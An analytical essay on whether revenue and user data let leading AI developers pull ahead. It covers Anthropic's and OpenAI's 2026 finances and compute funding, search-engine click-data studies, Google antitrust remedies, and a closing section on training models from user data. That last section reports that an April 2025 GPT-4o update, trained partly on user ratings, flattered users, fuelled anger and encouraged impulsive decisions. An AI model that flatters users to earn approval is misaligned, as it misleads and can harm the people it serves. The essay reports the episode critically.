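A leader's extra revenue enlarges its lead only if it buys compute that a rival couldn't buy with investors' money. Outsiders had little data to test this until 26 October 2026, when Anthropic published its accounts in the prospectus for its share sale, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). It added third-quarter results a week later. OpenAI's figures come from newspaper reports of documents it shows investors. Google, Meta and SpaceX combine their spending on models with spending on other businesses, so comparisons with them are rougher.

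### Anthropic's customers now cover its running costs

In 2025 investors paid for Anthropic's compute. The company took in $4.6 billion and made an operating loss of $8.1 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*, so it spent about $12.7 billion. Compute and infrastructure cost $7.3 billion of that, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus*. The other $5.4 billion, for salaries and everything else, was more than the company's revenue. Anthropic's position changed quickly in 2026.

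| Anthropic | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Compute as a share of revenue | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $4.6 billion | $7.3 billion | 159% | −$8.1 billion |
| First quarter 2026 | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | 72% | −$1.7 billion |
| Second quarter 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | 48% | +$1.0 billion |
| Third quarter 2026 | $17.0 billion | $9.8 billion | 58% | −$0.6 billion |

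The quarterly compute costs are calculated from the first-half total of $8.95 billion, the 48% share that Hindustan Times' *Don't expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* gives for the second quarter, and the nine-month increase in Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. The table leaves out the net losses that made headlines, such as $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, because they mostly record a rise in the value of notes that investors can swap for shares, a rise that cost Anthropic no cash.

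In the second quarter, Anthropic's revenue covered all its costs, including research on future models. The third quarter was close to break-even. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* describes a $2 billion non-cash charge for a donation-matching programme. Without that charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit. It had also bought $5 billion of short-term compute, at much higher prices than it pays under long contracts, because demand had exceeded the compute it had ordered.

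By the end of June 2026, investors had put $141.1 billion into Anthropic, and it still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it had used only $9.4 billion since its founding. OnlyCFO's *Anthropic's S-1* calculates that the business generated $3.4 billion of cash in the first half of the year after paying for equipment, which suggests that the total used had peaked at around $13 billion. The true peak may have been a little different because part of the first-half cash, as Anthropic acknowledged, came from the timing of payments to and from other companies. Either way, investors paid a fairly modest sum to fund Anthropic until customers could take over. OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 alone was almost as large.

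### OpenAI earns less and spends more

OpenAI lost $10.1 billion on its operations in the second quarter and $10.9 billion in the third, according to Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*. These losses exclude pay in shares, which added $2.6 billion in the third quarter, according to Kommersant's *WSJ*. Investors are therefore paying more than half of OpenAI's costs.

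Each company's total spending is its revenue plus its loss, or minus its profit. The Anthropic figures below use the adjusted profit margins, 19% and then 15%, from Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth*. These margins leave out some costs, as OpenAI's figures do.

| 2026 | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
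| Anthropic's spending | $9.4 billion | $14.4 billion |
| OpenAI's revenue | $6.7 billion | $10.0 billion |
| OpenAI's spending | $16.8 billion | $20.9 billion |
| OpenAI's spending as a multiple of Anthropic's | 1.8 | 1.4 |

In the third quarter, Anthropic earned $7 billion more than OpenAI but spent $6.5 billion less. In the loop-gain formula, s is the share of a leader's revenue advantage that rivals' outside capital does not match. Measured on total spending, s was below zero because OpenAI's investors more than made up for its lower revenue.

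OpenAI's total spending includes the compute to run ChatGPT for people who pay nothing, and only about 100 million people, or 8.5% of its weekly users, have a paid plan. OpenAI may therefore spend much more than Anthropic without training much more. The ratio of OpenAI's spending to Anthropic's is also falling. From one quarter to the next, Anthropic's spending rose by about 50% and OpenAI's by 25%, as we would expect if the revenue loop works with a delay.

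Most of the money covering OpenAI's losses came from one funding round. In February 2026 the company had commitments of $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and SoftBank, at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). By March the round had reached $122 billion, evidently including the February commitments, since the valuation had risen by the same amount to $852 billion. At the third quarter's rate, $122 billion would cover eleven quarters of operating losses.

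The next round was harder to raise. OpenAI wanted $30 billion or more at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, but cut the target to between $15 billion and $20 billion, at $1.25 trillion. It had received about $11 billion by 6 November, enough to cover one more quarter of losses. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value* attributes the cut to a fall in AI shares, worries about spending on data centres, and the chance of new obstacles to building them after the US midterm elections. OpenAI's sales weren't the problem, since they had just grown by half in three months.

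OpenAI's compute plans have also moved with investors' mood. It first planned to spend $1.4 trillion before the end of the decade, then cut that to $600 billion early in 2026. *OpenAI's Obsession With Data Centers Is Running Into Trouble* (Tangermann) quotes the analyst Daniel Newman, who attributed the cut to a market that didn't appreciate reckless spending. In July the company showed investors a new figure of $856 billion and an expected cash shortfall of $278 billion, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). If both July figures cover the same years, OpenAI expects investors and lenders to pay for no more than a third of its compute and customers to pay for the rest, so it expects to become dependent on revenue much as Anthropic is.

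### Advertising profits and an owner's capital

Google and Meta can pay for AI with advertising profits and, in Google's case, with income from cloud customers that include Anthropic. But AI now costs so much that even these companies are raising outside capital. In the week Anthropic filed its prospectus, Meta was seeking to raise as much as $95 billion, according to a Bloomberg report in Hindustan Times.

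Elon Musk's xAI has mostly relied on investors and its owner. It raised $20 billion in early 2026, including $3 billion from the Saudi company Humain, and then merged into SpaceX, which raised roughly $75 billion in a share sale in June. SpaceX now trains Grok and also rents chips to Anthropic. At the full rate of $3.1 billion a month, Anthropic would pay SpaceX more in seven months than xAI raised in its $20 billion round. The rent could pay for a great deal of future compute, but SpaceX can't train Grok on the chips Anthropic is using.

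### Revenue as a reason to lend and invest

Anthropic sold about $105 billion of new shares in November, even though customers now pay its bills, because it has to order compute long before it can use it. It books most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and pays as the capacity becomes available. The chips it used in the second quarter of 2026 were therefore mostly on order by the spring of 2025. Its revenue for all of 2024 was $386 million, less than a tenth of what those chips cost in that one quarter. Investors' backing made the order credible, and revenue from customers covered the cost when it came due.

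Anthropic told investors that demand for Claude has consistently exceeded its compute. It has $132 billion in the bank, but it should have ordered the chips it lacks a year earlier, and it can't buy them at normal prices however much revenue it earns in the current quarter. Revenue can still help a developer place larger orders for the following year, because it makes others more willing to put up money.

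The effect on shareholders is the easiest to measure. Anthropic's annualized revenue was $71 billion at the end of September 2026 and rose to $81 billion in October, according to *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $81 billion offering* (2026). Its listing price valued it at $1.5 trillion, counting stock options and similar claims, or 21 times the September figure. OpenAI's $1.25 trillion valuation was 25 times its September annualized revenue of $50 billion. But Anthropic's revenue includes the fees that its cloud partners keep, which rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of the year, about 17% of sales. Excluding those fees, Anthropic's multiple is also about 25.

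Investors were thus paying about the same per dollar of revenue at both companies. If that holds, each extra dollar of annual revenue adds $25 to a developer's value, so the developer can raise $1.25 more by selling a 5% stake, which exceeds the extra revenue itself. The runner-up can raise money on the same terms, so a revenue lead widens the funding gap in dollars but not in proportion.

The multiple is also unstable. Anthropic itself didn't change much in the six weeks before its IPO, but The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* reports large swings in what prospective buyers thought it was worth. They guessed up to $2 trillion in early October, $1.4–1.5 trillion after seeing that growth was slowing, and $1.2–1.3 trillion after the Nasdaq 100 fell 6.4% on 5 November. Two weeks later they bought shares at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, which closed 17% higher on the first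 day.

Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026) estimates that Anthropic will receive about $104.8 billion after fees. That is almost three-quarters of everything the company had raised up to June, in exchange for only about 7% of the company.

Lenders fund compute less directly. A company set up for the purpose borrows money, buys chips and rents them to Anthropic, and the chipmaker Broadcom guarantees much of the debt. The first such arrangement, Big Sky, raised $35 billion, and Broadcom announced another, worth $63 billion, on the day of the filing. Anthropic isn't the borrower, but its rent repays the lenders, and that rent comes from its customers. Broadcom's guarantee suggests that lenders didn't consider revenue from those customers enough security. Anthropic's own bonds are rated BB+, one step below the grade that many cautious funds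 require, as thezvi notes.

Suppliers offer credit too. Anthropic can draw up to $77 billion more from Amazon, Broadcom and Google through notes that convert into shares, and it has a $15 billion credit line from banks. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, found in Amazon's quarterly report that Amazon's credit becomes available in stages as it delivers the compute, so Anthropic can borrow at about the time it has to pay.

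### Suppliers that are also shareholders

Several of the companies that sell compute to the leading developers own shares in them as well.

| Supplier | Put into Anthropic | Put into OpenAI | What Anthropic has agreed to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | About $18 billion, up to $15 billion more | $50 billion committed | At least $110 billion |
| Google | About $33 billion | – | About $121 billion |
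| Microsoft | $1 billion | 27% stake | At least $44.9 billion |
| Nvidia | $10 billion | $30 billion | Buys and rents its chips through others |

Critics call such deals circular because the money a supplier invests returns to it as payment for compute. But the supplier can get its shares at a discount this way. Suppose a cloud company buys $10 billion of shares in a developer, which spends the money renting the cloud company's chips. If providing those chips costs the cloud company $6 billion, it has acquired $10 billion of shares for $6 billion. An ordinary investor has to pay the full price, so a supplier can afford to invest when others hesitate.

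Google's $33 billion would cover a little over a quarter of what Anthropic has promised to pay Google, and the rest has to come from customers or other investors. According to Exame's *OpenAI renegocia acordo com Microsoft e deve economizar US$ 97 bilhões* (2026), OpenAI used to owe Microsoft 20% of its revenue until 2030, which could have come to $135 billion. Microsoft agreed to cap these payments at $38 billion after receiving a 27% stake in OpenAI and OpenAI's promise to buy $250 billion of cloud services. OpenAI can put the roughly $97 billion it expects to save towards compute.

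Supplier investment weakens the revenue loop because suppliers have a reason to keep the runner-up in business even if they don't expect it to overtake the leader. A seller of chips or cloud services does better with two large customers bidding against each other than with one. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia have each invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic.

But there are limits to how much suppliers will invest. Nvidia's plan to invest $100 billion in OpenAI shrank to $30 billion, which Jensen Huang, its chief executive at the time, said might be its last investment before OpenAI listed. If a developer fails, a supplier that owns shares in it loses both a customer and the value of those shares. Suppliers are therefore likely to pull back when other investors do.

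### How much of each dollar reaches the next model

Only part of a developer's compute spending improves its next model. According to Tom's Hardware, in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on compute for paying customers, up to $640 million on compute for free users, and at least $5.9 billion on compute for training, research and its own use of Claude.

Anthropic spent about 15 cents of each dollar of revenue on running models for customers, 19 cents on partners' fees and marketing, and at least 36 cents on research compute. A year earlier, it spent more than a dollar on research compute for every dollar of revenue. Over that year, its revenue grew fourteenfold and its spending on research compute fivefold. Most of the added revenue couldn't go to research right away, because chip orders were based on expectations from a year or more before.

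Anthropic doesn't say how it divides research compute between experiments, which try out many ideas at small scale, and the final training run that produces a finished model. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 went on research and development, and that final training runs of released models took only a minority of that. Both kinds of spending matter for a lead, but rivals can avoid some of the spending on experiments. Once a method leaks or someone works out how a model was made, rivals can copy the method without paying for the failed experiments that led to it, though they still have to pay for their own training run.

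Some research spending only keeps a developer from falling behind. Because models less than six months old bring in most of Anthropic's revenue, OnlyCFO tried counting half of the research budget as a cost of serving customers. The share of revenue left after those costs fell from 85% to about 56%. The choice of half is arbitrary, but the exercise shows that a large part of the apparent surplus is spent on keeping up. It also implies a research budget of about $9.7 billion, including salaries. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) gives that figure for research computing alone, which can't be right because Anthropic's whole compute bill was smaller.

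A successful developer's customers also compete with its researchers for chips, which the simple flywheel leaves out. Anthropic runs all its chips as a single pool. When customers want more than the pool can supply, researchers can't use the chips that serve them, and new chips take a year or more to arrive. The company can turn customers away, take compute from research, or pay extra for short-term capacity. In the third quarter it paid extra, and its revenue per dollar of compute fell from $2.08 to about $1.73. During a shortage, a rival with plenty of chips and few customers may be able to train more.

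### When the loop runs backwards

Anthropic has to cover mostly fixed bills with income that mostly isn't fixed. The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO* reports that at the end of September the company had promised to spend $895.4 billion, nearly all on compute, with $69.8 billion due within a year and $447.5 billion before the end of 2030. It must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimum amounts whether or not it uses the capacity, though the SpaceX deal is easier to leave.

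About 80% of Anthropic's first-half revenue came from customers who pay by use, and many of them can cut back or leave at short notice. At the end of June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion in contracted sales that it had not yet delivered. That was less than 2% of the roughly $587 billion it had committed to minimum purchases and leases that had not yet started.

Some of those customers have already begun to pull back. Meta and Microsoft spent billions of dollars on Claude and have since urged staff to use in-house tools. In *It's Contract Renewal Season, But Some Customers Aren't Biting*, The Information's Stephanie Palazzolo writes that she has heard many accounts of large customers renegotiating their yearly contracts with developers. In August, Anthropic also cut off customers who had been breaking its rules. It estimates that they brought in 5–7% of its revenue from January to September.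 They probably included other AI developers training their models on Claude's answers, according to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. If so, the same sales that fed Anthropic's revenue loop also helped rivals catch up by imitating its models.

If demand stalls for a year, the developer's fixed payments keep rising, so it saves by hiring less, cancelling flexible contracts and running fewer experiments. Its next model is then weaker than it would have been, and more customers leave. Revenue falls, and investors pay less for each dollar of it. Amodei has warned that if growth came a year late, or ran at fivefold a year instead of tenfold, "then you go bankrupt".

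Two things would slow the spiral. The first is that a developer keeps its chips when it loses customers. Anthropic can move compute it must pay for anyway from serving customers to research at almost no extra cost, so a fall in sales would briefly give its researchers more compute. Research would suffer later, when the developer couldn't afford its next order of chips.

Anthropic also has about $236 billion in reserve, counting its June holdings and the proceeds of the share sale. If its commitments for late 2027 to 2030 are spread evenly, they come to about $116 billion a year, so the reserve would cover them for about two years even with no revenue and no other costs. The sale therefore looks like insurance against the loop reversing, with falling revenue reducing compute spending and, in turn, future revenue.

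Anthropic needs to grow a lot to meet those payments comfortably, but not as fast as it has been growing. If compute stays at 48% to 58% of revenue, as in the last two quarters, spending $116 billion on compute requires annual revenue of $200–240 billion, two and a half to three times October's run rate. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* also concluded that the company needs revenue in the hundreds of billions. If Anthropic kept adding $10 billion to its run rate every month, as it did in October, it would reach $200–240 billion in 12 to 16 months.

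A developer with excellent sales could still receive less compute than it ordered if investors lose confidence in its suppliers. Anthropic warned that some of its suppliers need outside finance to buy chips and might deliver late, or not at all, if lenders withdraw. Shares in three smaller providers of AI computing, CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN, fell by more than 30% in October, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Boasts $16B In H1 Sales Despite $80.7B Net Loss* reported.

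OpenAI has been through a mild version of this. By April it had reportedly missed its targets for revenue and users, and *OpenAI reportedly misses key internal revenue* (Chivers, 2026) described worries about whether it could support its spending. The $122 billion from its March funding round kept the company going until sales recovered, so there was no spiral. It has since signed for even more compute than Anthropic, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026) from AIStockWire, a small website that tracks these contracts. Most of the contract terms are secret, so outsiders can't tell how much OpenAI could cancel.

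### Signs that revenue has become the limit

Anthropic first outsold OpenAI between April and June 2026. Companies start using compute about 12 to 18 months after ordering it, so the effect of revenue on each company's compute should appear between the spring and the end of 2027. If Anthropic has pulled ahead on research compute by then, and OpenAI has had to postpone or cancel orders for lack of money, revenue will have become the limit on compute. If OpenAI is still outspending Anthropic while earning much less, investors are still making up the difference.

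A long fall in AI shares would be an even better test, because investors would stop treating the leader and the runner-up alike. There was a hint of this in autumn 2026, when OpenAI settled for about half of what it had wanted and Anthropic sold more shares than it had planned. But Anthropic was offering publicly traded shares and OpenAI was not, and only eight months earlier OpenAI had raised more than Anthropic did in its whole listing.

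Lenders' terms would also change. If banks lent against a developer's revenue without a guarantee from Broadcom, they would be treating that revenue as dependable. The developer could then pay for its next generation of chips while its rivals were still looking for investors.

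## What user data did for competition in web search

Google handles more than 90% of web searches in many countries, and people have argued for years about how much its users' data helps to keep it there. Search is a good test of the data loop because every search leaves a record of what somebody wanted and which result they chose, and economists have measured how much an engine improves as those records accumulate. They have found fairly consistently that an engine soon has all the data it can use for common searches, but that more data keeps helping with unusual ones.

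### How clicks improve the results

A search engine works from an index, a stored directory of web pages, and from records of what people clicked on after past searches. If most people who type a certain phrase choose the third result, the engine can move it to the top. It also uses clicks from similar searches, so the clicks of people who typed "Lady Gaga best songs" improve the results for "Lady Gaga best hits".

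Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2023) give a small example in *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* A search engine receives a query it has never seen but has click data for three similar ones. Across those three, users clicked on page B six times, page A five times, and pages C and D twice each, so the engine lists the pages in the order B, A, C, D. If each page's clicks under each old query are halved and rounded down, A and B keep two clicks each, but C and D disappear from the results because neither had more than one click under any single query. Losing half the data does much less harm to results for a common search, because half of a million clicks point to the same pages as the full million.

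### Queries the engines had never seen

*Scale Effects in Web Search* (He, Kannan and colleagues, 2017) studied a browser's records of hundreds of billions of searches on two large engines. It measured quality by click-through rate, which is how often people click on what the engine shows them. Queries with a long history had higher rates, but the benefit flattened quickly. The part of the rate that depends on past clicks grew in proportion to the square root of their logarithm, so it doubles between 10 and 10,000 clicks but would need ten quadrillion clicks to double again.

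Even that pattern may exaggerate the value of data, because popular queries can be easier to answer. Almost everyone who types the name of a bank wants the bank's website. He and colleagues therefore studied nearly new queries, which had fewer than 200 clicks in the first three months of the year and between 1,000 and 2,000 over the whole year. They found about 8,000 on one engine and 10,000 on the other, and compared each query with itself as its clicks accumulated. The click-through rate started at around 70% and rose by about 2 percentage points over the first 1,000 clicks, with a likely range of 1 to 3. The gap between rare and popular queries was around 20 points, so most of it probably came from how easy the queries were.

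The engine had learned to put the right pages nearer the top. Better pages might also have appeared on the web during the year, but about 98% of clicks went to pages already known to the engine, and that share stayed the same throughout.

Two percentage points may matter more than they seem to. If a newcomer with no click records could reach 60% on rare queries, the engines would be competing over the ten points between 60% and 70%, and 2 or 3 points would be 20–30% of that range. The 60% is a guess that He and colleagues use only to illustrate the problem.

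They also found that search engines often have relevant data even for queries that look rare. By grouping pages that people reached from similar searches, they reduced 1.1 billion different queries to about 118 million things people were looking for. Both engines gave excellent results the first time anyone typed "Pasadena Ethiopian Restaurant", because they already had plenty of data on similar phrases. Once the researchers counted clicks on related queries, only about 10% of queries had fewer than 1,000 relevant records. He and colleagues estimated that a thousand searches for related queries raised the click-through rate by about 2 points, but the estimate was so imprecise that the true gain could be close to zero.

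They concluded that more data would help both engines on perhaps half of all the different queries people type, which make up about 15% of searches. They also thought a major algorithm improvement could outweigh the larger engine's advantage.

### Knowing the user as well as the query

An engine can also learn about the person searching. Hagiu and Wright's theory distinguishes between learning from all users and learning about one user, but Schäfer and Sapi (2023), in *Complementarities in learning from data*, found in Yahoo's records that the two reinforce each other in search. If the engine knows a good deal about the people who searched for a phrase, it can learn from their clicks which results suit which kind of person.

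*Data Network Effects* (2019), an early draft of the same research, uses 32 days of data from July 2010, covering about 80 million searches for 67,000 phrases. Schäfer and Sapi counted a search as successful if the user's last click was on the top result. Among phrases that began the month with a 25% success rate and received 10,000 searches, the rate rose by about 8 percentage points when the users had long search histories and by 4.8 points when they had short ones.

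Yahoo didn't assign people to phrases at random, so heavy users may have searched for things that were easier to learn. The histories were also short, because the sample recorded only about three searches per user. By contrast, Lesley Chiou and Catherine Tucker, whose work Schäfer and Sapi discuss, studied a change in how long search engines kept user data and found no sign that shorter retention made the results worse.

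However, Schäfer and Sapi (2020), in *Learning from Data and Network Effects*, infer that a search engine with longer histories of its users could improve faster than an equally efficient rival with as many users. If they are right, counting users understates the advantage of a company like Google, which knows its users from many products.

### An experiment on a small search engine

Schäfer and Sapi, like He and colleagues, could only observe how much data an engine had. Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2025, published version) could change it, because Cliqz, a small search engine in Munich, agreed to run an experiment. Cliqz took the queries that German users of its software typed in one week of April 2020 and sorted them into five groups, from most to least common.

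| Group of queries | Average searches in the week | Share of traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Most common 0.2% | 72.1 | 11% |
| Next 0.8% | 9.8 | 6% |
| Next 4% | 3.2 | 10% |
| Next 20% | 1.2 | 18% |
| Least common 75% | 1.0 | 56% |

The two rarest groups together made up 74% of traffic. Klein and colleagues drew 1,000 queries from each group, and Cliqz produced results for every query 12 times, using between 0.1% and 100% of its click records while keeping its index and algorithm the same. The researchers also collected Google's and Bing's results for the same queries. About 565 people then rated the top five results for 493 of the queries on a seven-point scale, without knowing which engine had produced them.

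For the three more common groups of queries, Cliqz's results stopped improving once it had about 20% of its data, and the raters liked them about as much as Google's and Bing's. For the two rarest groups, quality was much lower and still rising when Cliqz used all its data. Google's ratings fell only slightly from the most common queries to the rarest, and Bing's fell a little more. Averaged over all queries, Google came first, Bing second and Cliqz a distant third, the same order as their market shares in Germany.

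The raters' scores include queries for which Cliqz returned no results. According to the supplement to the published paper, this happened for 250 of the 493 queries when Cliqz used 1% of its data, for 64 with 10%, and for 16 with all of it. Fifteen of those 16 were rare queries. Google and Bing always returned results.

Klein and colleagues think their method understates the value of data, because Cliqz didn't retrain its algorithm on the smaller records and because real small samples would be noisier. But for rare queries, their rounding overstates it. A page with a single recorded click lost that click at any level below 100%, whereas about half of such pages would keep their click in a random half of the data. This may explain some of the improvement between 50% and 100%.

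The experiment also can't show whether Cliqz would have matched Google if it had had Google's data. The 2023 version of the paper suggested it would. The published version leaves the question open because Google's algorithm may also be better at handling rare queries.

Cliqz's software, available as a browser or a Firefox add-on, recorded the searches people made on any engine, including Google, and what they clicked on. This let Cliqz learn from Google's results without Google's cooperation, much as an AI developer can train on a competitor's answers. But Cliqz still didn't have enough data on rare queries. It ran the experiment on 27 April 2020, announced two days later that it was closing, and shut down on 1 May.

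Lei, Chen and Sen (2023), in *The Value of External Data for Digital Platforms*, ran a similar test with a Chinese technology company that used a leading search engine's data to suggest searches to its users. When they cut off that data for some users, the click-through rate on the suggestions fell by 4.6%, according to Klein and colleagues. In this case, quality fell even though the company's algorithm could adjust to the loss.

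### Why returns diminish without running out

Hal Varian, Google's longtime chief economist, has argued that extra data soon adds little to the quality of predictions. If so, a competitor with a good algorithm could match Google with far fewer users. Geoffrey Manne and Joshua Wright argued in 2011 that Google, Yahoo and Bing already had more data than they could profitably use, according to *Geoff Manne and Josh Wright on Search Engine Data*, a page from ICLE, the research centre that Manne heads. Schäfer and Sapi summarise a study of Amazon's sales forecasts, which found that each additional week of data on a product improved the forecasts less than the one before, and that data on similar products didn't noticeably help.

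The evidence on individual queries supports Varian. Studies by Di He and colleagues and by Tobias Klein and colleagues both found that a query's results improve more slowly as its clicks accumulate. But a search engine handles billions of different queries, and it has so few clicks on many of them that more would still improve the results.

He and colleagues note that errors in this kind of learning shrink with the square root of the amount of data. Suppose a leader receives 90% of searches and a rival 10%, and each engine's error after one search is set at 100. For a query typed a million times a year, the leader's error falls to about 0.1 and the rival's to about 0.3. For a query typed 100 times a year, the leader's error is about 11 and the rival's about 32. The rival's error is three times as large in both cases, but users would notice the difference only for the rare query.

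The leader doesn't run out of rare queries either. Google said in 2007 that 20–25% of the queries it received each day had not appeared in the previous month. People keep searching for new products, events and names, and an engine with more users sees these searches sooner. More data can therefore keep improving the engine as a whole, even though each additional search helps less with any given query.

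How much this matters depends on the engine's size. He et al. estimated that two large engines were short of data on about 15% of searches, while rare queries made up 74% of the traffic that Cliqz recorded. The studies define rarity differently, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. But a query that Cliqz received once in a week could be one that Google received hundreds of times. As an engine grows, data is scarce for a smaller share of its searches.

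People on both sides of this dispute have something to gain. Most of He's co-authors worked for Microsoft, which owns Bing and had told the European Commission that newcomers would struggle to collect enough data. Varian worked for Google. Jens Prüfer, one of Klein's co-authors, has argued since 2012 that large search engines should have to share data. The Cliqz experiment is the most persuasive evidence because the researchers changed only the data and the raters didn't know which engine they were judging.

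All three studies are also old by the standards of AI. Search engines can now use language models to match a rare query to pages by meaning, even if nobody has clicked on those pages. That could make click records less valuable for rare queries, where they used to matter most, and none of the studies tests this.

### What the courts and regulators did about data

In August 2024 a US federal judge, Amit Mehta, ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, mainly through exclusive deals that made it the default search engine on Apple's and other companies' devices. He found that user data improves search results, and that the deals did lasting harm partly because they deprived rivals of the searches they needed to improve. He also credited much of the quality of Google's search engine to its engineers and business decisions.

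The US government wanted Google to sell its Chrome browser. In September 2025 Judge Amit Mehta refused to order the sale, but he banned exclusive deals and ordered Google to give qualified competitors some of its index and some of its data on how users interact with results. Google must also supply them with search results to show their own users, an arrangement called syndication.

More than a year later, rivals were still waiting for much of this. At a hearing on 30 October, Mehta complained about how long the preparations were taking (Koenig 2026, *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays*). Google says that the government's demands go beyond his order (Law360, *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*). In mid-November, a technical committee that oversees the measures told Mehta that Google could also share syndicated results with AI companies while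 preventing "grounding", in which an AI model bases its answers on search results (Koenig 2026, *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results*).

Both sides have appealed. Google argues that it earned its position, and wants the appeals court to overturn the monopoly ruling and the orders to share data and results (Koenig, 2026, *Google Makes Last DC Circ. Push Against DOJ's Search Win*). The government wants to keep the ruling and to stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost, 2026, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*). In October, Google and the government jointly asked the court to hear the case as early as 9 December 2026 (Koenig, 2026, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*).

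The European Union has set more detailed rules. Its Digital Markets Act requires the largest online companies to open parts of their services to competitors, and Google has had to comply since March 2024. In July 2026 the European Commission found that Google's offer of search data was too limited and its conditions too restrictive, according to Macfarlanes' *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026). The Commission then specified which data on queries, clicks, views and rankings Google must share, how to anonymise it and how to set the price. AI services with a search function are also eligible for the data.

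Rare queries were a main point of dispute. Google wanted to filter the data in a way that would have removed more than 90% of unique queries, but the Commission refused (Rijo, 2026, *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries*). A rare query is more likely to identify the person who typed it, since it may contain a name, a street or an unusual illness. The strictest privacy filter would therefore remove the data that small engines need most. Google has asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision and to suspend it in the meantime.

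### How much of Google's dominance came from data

Google didn't need click data to get started. In the 1990s Yahoo, then the leader, sorted websites by hand, while Google's original algorithm ranked a page by the links to it from other pages. Google began using its records of clicks only in 2001, and by 2003 it led the market. A newcomer with a better method overtook a company with more users. But Yahoo wasn't using clicks to rank pages in those years, so Google never had to overcome the kind of advantage it later had.

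When a product is free, small differences in quality can produce large differences in market share. Bruegel's *Search engines, big data and network effects* (2016) argues that search engines compete almost entirely on quality, so the best one can quickly gain users or even dominate the market. Users save no money by choosing a worse engine. This could explain why Google is used far more than Bing, even though Klein and colleagues found only a moderate gap in quality between them.

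Habit, brand and default settings could also explain Google's lead. When Klein and colleagues surveyed Dutch people who knew of other search engines, the three most common reasons for using Google were that its results were good, that it was well known, and that it was the standard engine on their device. In February 2023, after investing $10 billion in OpenAI, Microsoft added the company's chatbot technology to Bing, and some commentators expected Bing to win many users. But search engines' global market shares hardly changed between May 2022 and September 2024. Klein and colleagues suggest that this shows how little a better algorithm can do against a data advantage. However, market shares would also have stayed the same if people never changed their default engine, and a chatbot doesn't necessarily improve the ranking of results for rare queries.

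Mandatory data sharing could help distinguish between these explanations once it takes effect. If rivals' results for rare queries improve but their market shares don't grow, something other than data is keeping users at Google. Klein and colleagues call data sharing necessary for competition but probably not sufficient.

Bing had far fewer searches than Google, yet raters found its results only moderately worse, while those of Cliqz, a small engine, were much worse. Data did more to keep small engines out than to separate the two largest. If AI models learn from their users in a similar way, usage data would protect the few developers with very large numbers of users from newcomers, but much less from each other.

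## Whether user data makes AI models better

A search engine can reorder its results almost as soon as people click on them, but the developer of a language model has to turn users' behavior into training examples and adjust the model's parameters, which can make the model worse at something else. Developers can draw on conversations, ratings, users' decisions to keep or discard code, and records of agents at work. Companies have reported gains from some of these, but the gains are mostly small or confined to one product.

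### Conversations as training text

The simplest way to use this data is to add users' conversations to the next model's training text. The old model wrote much of that text, and the new one learns little from those parts. The useful parts come from users, such as their questions, documents and corrections. For example, a programmer who replies that a function no longer exists gives the AI developer new information. But most users don't explain what went wrong, and a user who stops replying may have found the answer or given up.

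Conversations also contain names, illnesses and company secrets, which a model can memorise and repeat to strangers, so developers have to clean them before training on them. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) describes tools that filter out or obscure sensitive data. It also tells users that sharing their chats will help future Claude models improve at coding, analysis and reasoning, but gives no figures.

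User data also takes time to improve a model. GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, received five major updates in its first year, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). That is about one every ten weeks, and a rival may release a better model between updates.

### Ratings and the flattering GPT-4o

Ratings are easier to use because users have already judged the answers. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a system scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's scores reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

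On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o. For the first time, the scores used to train the model included users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI blamed a combination of changes, including some to the model's memory and the freshness of its data, for weakening the main score, which had been limiting flattery. Users' ratings probably made this worse, because people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. The company's automated tests had looked good, and a small group of trial users had liked the new model. Some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response.

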